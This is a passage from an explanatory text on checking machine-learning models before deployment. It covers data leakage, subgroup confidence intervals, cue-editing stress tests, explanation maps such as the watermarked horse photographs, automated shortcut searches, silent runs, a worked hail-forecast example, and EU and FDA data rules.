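One external validation estimates a trained model's average performance on one new set of cases. Among the Camelyon17 models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, it would distinguish those that still worked at the new hospital from those that did no better than chance there. A poor result is good evidence that a model isn't ready for that hospital, though a new cut-off may be enough to fix it.

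If developers retrain a model that did well on new data, they need to test it again, even if they used the same training data, because the earlier success may have depended on the random seed. Success at one hospital also doesn't guarantee success at another. In Salaudeen and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between the models' original held-out accuracy and their new accuracy was 0.81 at one of the two new Camelyon17 hospitals and 0.48 at the other, so the held-out scores predicted the models' order much better at the first.

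A hospital that compares two models on its own patients and picks the one with the higher average could pick the one that is worse for 70% of them, as in the example where the other 30% gained. It would notice this only if it also examined the results by group.

Finally, a good score doesn't show what the model relied on. Reliance on a misleading cue present at both hospitals, such as the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung, would go unnoticed.

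## Checks before deployment

No single test catches every fault, so a team needs several checks with different weaknesses. The checks below start with the data, because biased labels would distort every later score. The costs are rough guesses for a small team. Any result in the last column should stop a release until the team explains or fixes it.

| Check | Rough cost | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
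| 1. Trace records and labels | Days of reading and interviews | The labels systematically miss or misstate cases that matter |
| 2. Compare coverage with the place of use | Hours, plus any new data | An important kind of case has too few examples to test |
| 3. Try simple and partial-input baselines | Hours | A model without essential information nearly matches the full model |
| 4. Split by source, place and time | Several rounds of training | The score on unseen sources is too low for the intended use |
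| 5. Report results by group | Extra labelled cases for small groups | The interval for an important group includes unacceptable error rates |
| 6. Change a suspected cue | Editing and checking a few hundred examples | Predictions often change although the right answer does not |
| 7. Inspect explanations | Days of expert time | They point to an irrelevant cue, and editing that cue changes predictions |
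| 8. Run silently on live cases | Weeks or months | Live results are clearly worse than the test results |

### Tracing the records

A team can take about fifty records and find out who or what created each one, why, and who decided on the label. It should also ask which cases never entered the dataset. With these checks, teams would have discovered before training that the "no hail" entries were missing and that the COVID-19 and healthy X-rays came from different sources.

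Someone also has to check that each input would be available when the model makes its prediction. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that used blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. A patient who takes these drugs usually has the diagnosis already. The problem was less obvious when Epic used antibiotics to predict sepsis, because doctors prescribe antibiotics for many other reasons.

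Developers can record the answers in two common documents, a datasheet, which describes a dataset in a standard format, and a model card, which lists a model's intended uses and its results for different groups of users. But people can only document what they know, and the researchers who used Mount Sinai's X-rays did not know at first that some had reversed colours.

### Comparing coverage with the place of use

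The team then lists the kinds of case it expects in use and counts how many of each its data contains. If a model makes no errors on n independent test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If it makes no errors on 30 portable X-rays, for example, its error rate on them could still be 10%, and showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 X-rays without an error.

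If the team has unlabelled records from where the model will be used, it can also train a classifier to distinguish them from the training records. An AUC near 0.5 suggests that the inputs are similar. A high AUC is only a reason to investigate further, since hospitals differ in many harmless ways. Neither method detects kinds of cases that are both unlisted and missing from the sample, or cases where the same input now has a different correct answer.

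### Baselines that should do badly

The team can compare the full model with a simple baseline, such as tumour grade alone, and a partial-input baseline, such as a classifier that is given only one sentence of a pair. If either performs nearly as well as the full model, a shortcut may be available, or the full model may add little. Neither baseline can show which cues the full model uses.

A check that uses only part of the input can also miss a cue that depends on the rest. A classifier given only the second sentence cannot count how many of its words also appear in the first, so it could not have found the word-overlap shortcut.

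A surprisingly large lead over a simple baseline should also worry a team. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars with shared code and data. They found errors in four, the same four that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression. After correction, the complex models did no better in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

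### Data leakage and how to split the data

All four papers had data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan define this as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that comes from how people collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship does not exist in the population the researchers want to draw conclusions about, so leakage usually makes a model look better than it is.

They describe eight types:

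- The researchers have no separate test set, process the training and test data together, choose the inputs using both, or leave duplicates in both. (These are four types.)
- The model uses an input that it should not have.
- The test data come from before some of the training data, are related to them, or are a biased sample of the population. (These are three types.)

Kapoor and Narayanan's survey found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. They call this a lower bound because most of the reviews they drew on were based only on the papers, not the code. Many people use "leakage" only for information that would not be available at prediction time, but their broader definition also covers biased test samples, including the hospital differences in Zech and colleagues' X-ray study.

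A random split can mislead, most clearly when records are related. Suppose each patient has four X-rays, and developers put a random 80% of the images in the training set and the rest in the test set. For a given test image, the chance that the patient's other three images are all in the test set too is 0.2³, or 0.8%. About 99% of test images therefore show a patient who also appears in the training set.

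Suppose also that the model is 70% accurate on new patients. For half of the patients whose other images were in the training set, it recognises the anatomy and repeats the earlier label, which is right 95% of the time. Its measured accuracy is then about 82%, but the extra 12 points disappear on new patients. (These figures are invented.) Putting all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set removes the problem. Oversampling a rare disease before splitting causes a similar problem, because copies of the same record can end up in both sets.

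*Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* shows how much data leakage can inflate reported scores. The researchers rebuilt methods from five publications on judging image and video quality, and got much lower scores than those published. When they deliberately added leakage errors to their own code, they reproduced the published figures for four of the five.

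How to split the data into training and test sets depends on what the team claims the model can do. If the model is meant to work on new patients, no patient's records should appear in both sets. If it is meant to work at new hospitals, the same applies to each hospital's records. A forecasting model should be trained only on data from before the test period. Block cross-validation holds out each block of related records in turn, which gives a score for each hospital or district. The model has to be retrained each round, so the team can vary the random seed at the same time and see how much the results depend on it.

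Kapoor and Narayanan wrote a form to help researchers find leakage, with 21 questions about the split, the inputs and the test population. They report that it would have caught the errors in all four civil war papers. But readers can't verify the answers without the code and data, and no split exposes a misleading cue or labelling error that is present at every source.

### Results by group

A team should choose which groups to compare before it sees the results. If it compares 20 groups using 95% intervals, on average one interval will miss the true value by chance.

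The team should compare its limit with the whole confidence interval for the error rate, not just the measured rate. Suppose a hospital will accept a model that misses at most 10% of sick patients, and the model misses 2 of 40 in one group, or 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4% to 16.5%. Because it extends above 10%, the team needs more cases to tell whether the model meets the limit for that group.

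Researchers often leave out this calculation. Nine of the 12 civil war papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty when they compared models. Kapoor and Narayanan further analyzed one of these papers, whose test data had only 11 outbreaks of war. Its reported AUC was 0.85, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

Results broken down by group don't show how a model performs on groups that nobody recorded. OODSelect can search for such groups, but it needs hundreds of trained models and may return a set of patients that nobody can describe.

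### Changing a suspected cue

If the team suspects that the model relies on a cue, it can run a stress test by adding the cue to some examples and removing it from others. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give a simple measure for images. They add the cue to images that lack it and that the model does not assign to the class linked with it, then calculate the share that switch to that class. If 180 of 200 images switch, the score is 0.9. They treated a score above 0.85 as reliance on the cue, and scores below 0.1 for every cue and class as no reliance.

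The team also needs a control edit, such as an unrelated mark of the same size, because any strange change to an image may change a model's output. The check works well for a tag in the corner of an X-ray, but poorly when nobody can change the cue on its own, as with two mutations that affect the same tumour tissue. It also requires somebody to suspect the cue beforehand.

### How an explanation map is computed

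An explanation map marks the parts of an input that contributed most to a prediction, and may therefore suggest a cue that nobody had thought of. One way to compute it is layer-wise relevance propagation. It divides the model's output f(x) among the d inputs, such as pixels, so that

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

where R₁ is the relevance of the first pixel, and so on. The calculation runs backwards through the network. In its basic form, each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to each one's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection.

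Suppose the output for "horse" is 8. A unit that responds to printed text has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, so it contributes 6. A unit that responds to horses' heads has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2, so it contributes the other 2. The text unit therefore receives three-quarters of the relevance and passes it down towards the pixels of the text, which stand out on the map.

Other methods calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would affect the output. A third approach hides parts of the input and records how the prediction changes, which requires no access to the model's internals.

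### The horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied relevance propagation to an older type of image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier had an excellent test score for horses, but on some horse pictures the relevance map highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photographs came from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. The collection's organisers and users had overlooked the watermarks for years.

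The researchers then edited the pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the prediction of "horse", and adding one to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the predictions of a neural network fine-tuned on the same collection, so only the first model depended on it.

Inspecting thousands of maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy, which groups similar maps together. For the horses, it found one group of maps that highlighted the horse and rider, one that highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two that highlighted tags. It also revealed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding the researchers had added to the borders to make the images square. They had missed this when they inspected the maps by hand.

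### Cues that nobody suspects

A highlighted copyright tag obviously has nothing to do with horses, but Adebayo and colleagues tested harder cases. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class. They then compared maps from models that relied on the cue with maps from models that did not.

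When the model relied on the tag, the maps usually highlighted it in images that contained it. If the user had only images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign of a problem. The methods did badly with the blurred background throughout.

The maps also highlighted the tag when the model didn't rely on it. The researchers measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1 and random images score close to 0. For hand X-rays, the four methods averaged 0.65 to 0.81 when the model relied on the tag, and 0.46 to 0.61 when it didn't. For dogs, the ranges were 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81, so a user could learn almost nothing from a highlighted tag about whether the model used it.

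In a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Those who did not know about the possible spurious cues gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations may therefore have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. Among participants who did know about the cues, the only group to reject it (median 2) used a concept-based method, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

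Whether explanations can detect unknown spurious correlations is still an open question. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation in the same situation, and claims that some may detect them. Any explanation should be held to the standard in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, where Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation counts as evaluation only if it makes a claim that a test could disprove, gives the same result when repeated, and predicts how the model will behave. The finding about horse tags met the first requirement, because removing the tag might have left the model's output unchanged, which would have disproved the finding. A map that highlights nothing odd does not justify approving a model.

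### Automated searches in text

Two systems from 2026 automate part of the search for possible spurious correlations. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for wording cues in MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. They gave a language model 5,000 unlabeled examples and had it propose surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", each written as a line of code that returns true or false. Removing duplicates and faulty code reduced 625 proposals to 172. They then kept 10 patterns whose link with a label was statistically significant in both halves of the data.

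A pattern in the data need not affect the model. To screen for that, Ravuru and Srivastava used examples where the cue points to one label but the right answer is another. For a negation linked with "contradiction", let r₁ be the share of these examples that the model nevertheless calls contradictions, and r₀ the corresponding share among examples without a negation. The usual test statistic is

z = (r₁ − r₀) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)]

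where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of examples and r is the share in both groups combined. If the model wrongly answers "contradiction" for 60 of 400 examples with a negation and 240 of 4,000 without one, z is about 6.8. A value above 1.64 would be significant at the 5% level. (The counts are invented.)

All 10 patterns passed this test on both BERT and RoBERTa, a related model. But sentences with a negation may be harder for other reasons, which would raise r₁ even if the model ignored the negation. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. In a manual check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 kept the right label. The edits confirmed nine patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Removing word overlap had the largest average effect, lowering the probability of "entailment" by 15 percentage points.

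The pattern that failed the test on both models, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, had the strongest link with its label in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation does not guarantee a shortcut. But removing the pattern still lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as the 7.9 points for removing a negation, a pattern that passed. The failed pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

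Retraining BERT with the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy on HANS, the word-overlap test, by up to 12.6 points. The method can find only patterns that short code can express, which excludes most shortcuts involving topic or style. An edit may also change more than the intended pattern. The researchers confirmed shortcuts in only two models, both fairly small and old.

### Automated searches in sound

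In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained models to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each target sound, they trained one model on clips that also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and another on clips without it. Four of the five models trained with a second sound did significantly worse when that sound was absent. The liquid model was trained on clips with women speaking, and its score fell from 0.85 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The dog model, trained on clips with ticking clocks, showed no sign of relying on the ticking.

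To find out what the models relied on, the researchers hid 100-millisecond pieces of each clip and measured how the predictions changed. They kept the most important tenth of the sound, and six audio-language models described it. Another language model summarised the descriptions, and the researchers kept each idea that at least three of the six audio-language models had produced.

This clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. The fourth, wind with birds, appeared only as "continuous sound". Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms for models without a shortcut, which is true of the five second sounds they chose, but the list for the applause model trained without laughter included "beep" and "explosion". They attribute "explosion" to a misidentified burst of applause and "beep" to music cut short. Someone who did not know what to expect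 would have had to investigate both, so the output is better treated as a list of possible shortcuts to test with the editing check.

### Running the model silently

In a silent run, the model receives live cases and the team stores its predictions, but decision-makers don't see them. This exposes faults that old records can hide, such as a blood test that arrives after the prediction is due or a new machine that reports different units. It also prevents one kind of leakage, because the team saves each prediction before anyone knows the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a small deployment is one of the most common recommendations for finding leakage in commercial systems.

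The time needed to collect enough cases depends on how common the outcome is. If 5% of patients develop a condition, a team that wants 100 positive cases needs about 2,000 patients. A ward with 20 admissions a day would take 100 days to admit that many.

A silent run does not show what happens when people act on the predictions. The asthma rule would have passed a silent run, because doctors would have kept sending asthma patients to intensive care. If a silent run goes well, a hospital can then run a trial like the one Cooper and colleagues proposed, in which only some doctors see the predictions.

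### All eight checks on a hail model

Suppose a team trains a hail model on public reports and includes population density among its inputs. As in the earlier example, hail falls on 10% of storm days in both the city and the countryside, but the model predicts 8% in the city and 2% in the countryside because people report hail at those rates.

| Check | What the team does | Result |
|---|---|---|
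| Records and labels | Asks where the "no hail" labels came from | Warning: storms without reports count as "no hail" even where few people live |
| Coverage | Counts storm days in both areas | No warning: it has plenty of each |
| Partial input | Predicts reports from population density alone | Warning: the AUC is about 0.66 |
| Splits | Tests on unseen districts and later years | No warning if people there report hail at similar rates |
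| Groups | Compares forecasts with reports in each area | No warning: they agree |
| Changed cue | Keeps the storm and changes only the population density | Warning: the forecast falls from 8% to 2% |
| Explanations | Looks at which inputs matter most | Possible warning: population density matters a great deal |
| Silent run | Compares live forecasts with new reports | No warning: they agree again |

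The splits, the group results and the silent run reveal no problem because all three treat reports as correct. Changing the cue is more informative, but only because the team included population density as a separate input. If the model inferred location from elevation and humidity, the team could not change the location without also changing the weather.

To check a hail model for population bias, the team compares its average forecasts for similar storms in populated and empty areas. The storms are matched by radar-estimated hail size, hour, season and distance from the radar. If hail alone determined the forecasts, the averages should be about the same. An average of 8% in populated areas and 2% in empty ones would be strong evidence that the model had learned where people report hail.

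Radar can be wrong too, so the team also needs direct measurements. It could put hail pads (foam sheets that hailstones dent) at randomly chosen sites in both areas. If the rural pads recorded hail on 20 of 200 separate storm days, the interval for the true rate would be about 7% to 15%, far above the forecast of 2%. The same result in the city would be consistent with both the forecast of 8% and the true rate of 10%. The team should not release this model to farmers.

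### Legal duties on data

In the European Union, some of these checks will become compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which the system will be used. Providers must examine where the data came from, how they were labelled, what they are supposed to measure, and which gaps or biases could cause harm. The article sets no minimum sample size or accuracy for any group.

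According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and biometrics, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the applicable date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A public hail forecast would probably fall outside both groups.

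In *Digital Omnibus On AI*, the lawyer De Smedt (2026) adds that the political agreement behind the amendment restored a "strict necessity" standard for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. A company that wants to report results by ethnicity may therefore have to show that it cannot manage without such data. The agreement also allows the Act's requirements to be limited where product laws, including those for medical devices, already contain equivalent ones. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly bought time.

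In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles call for data that represent the intended patients, and for test data that are independent of the training data, taking into account any patients, equipment or sites the two sets share. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 also recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected and labelled their data and report performance for relevant subgroups. Such guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can use another approach if it satisfies the law.
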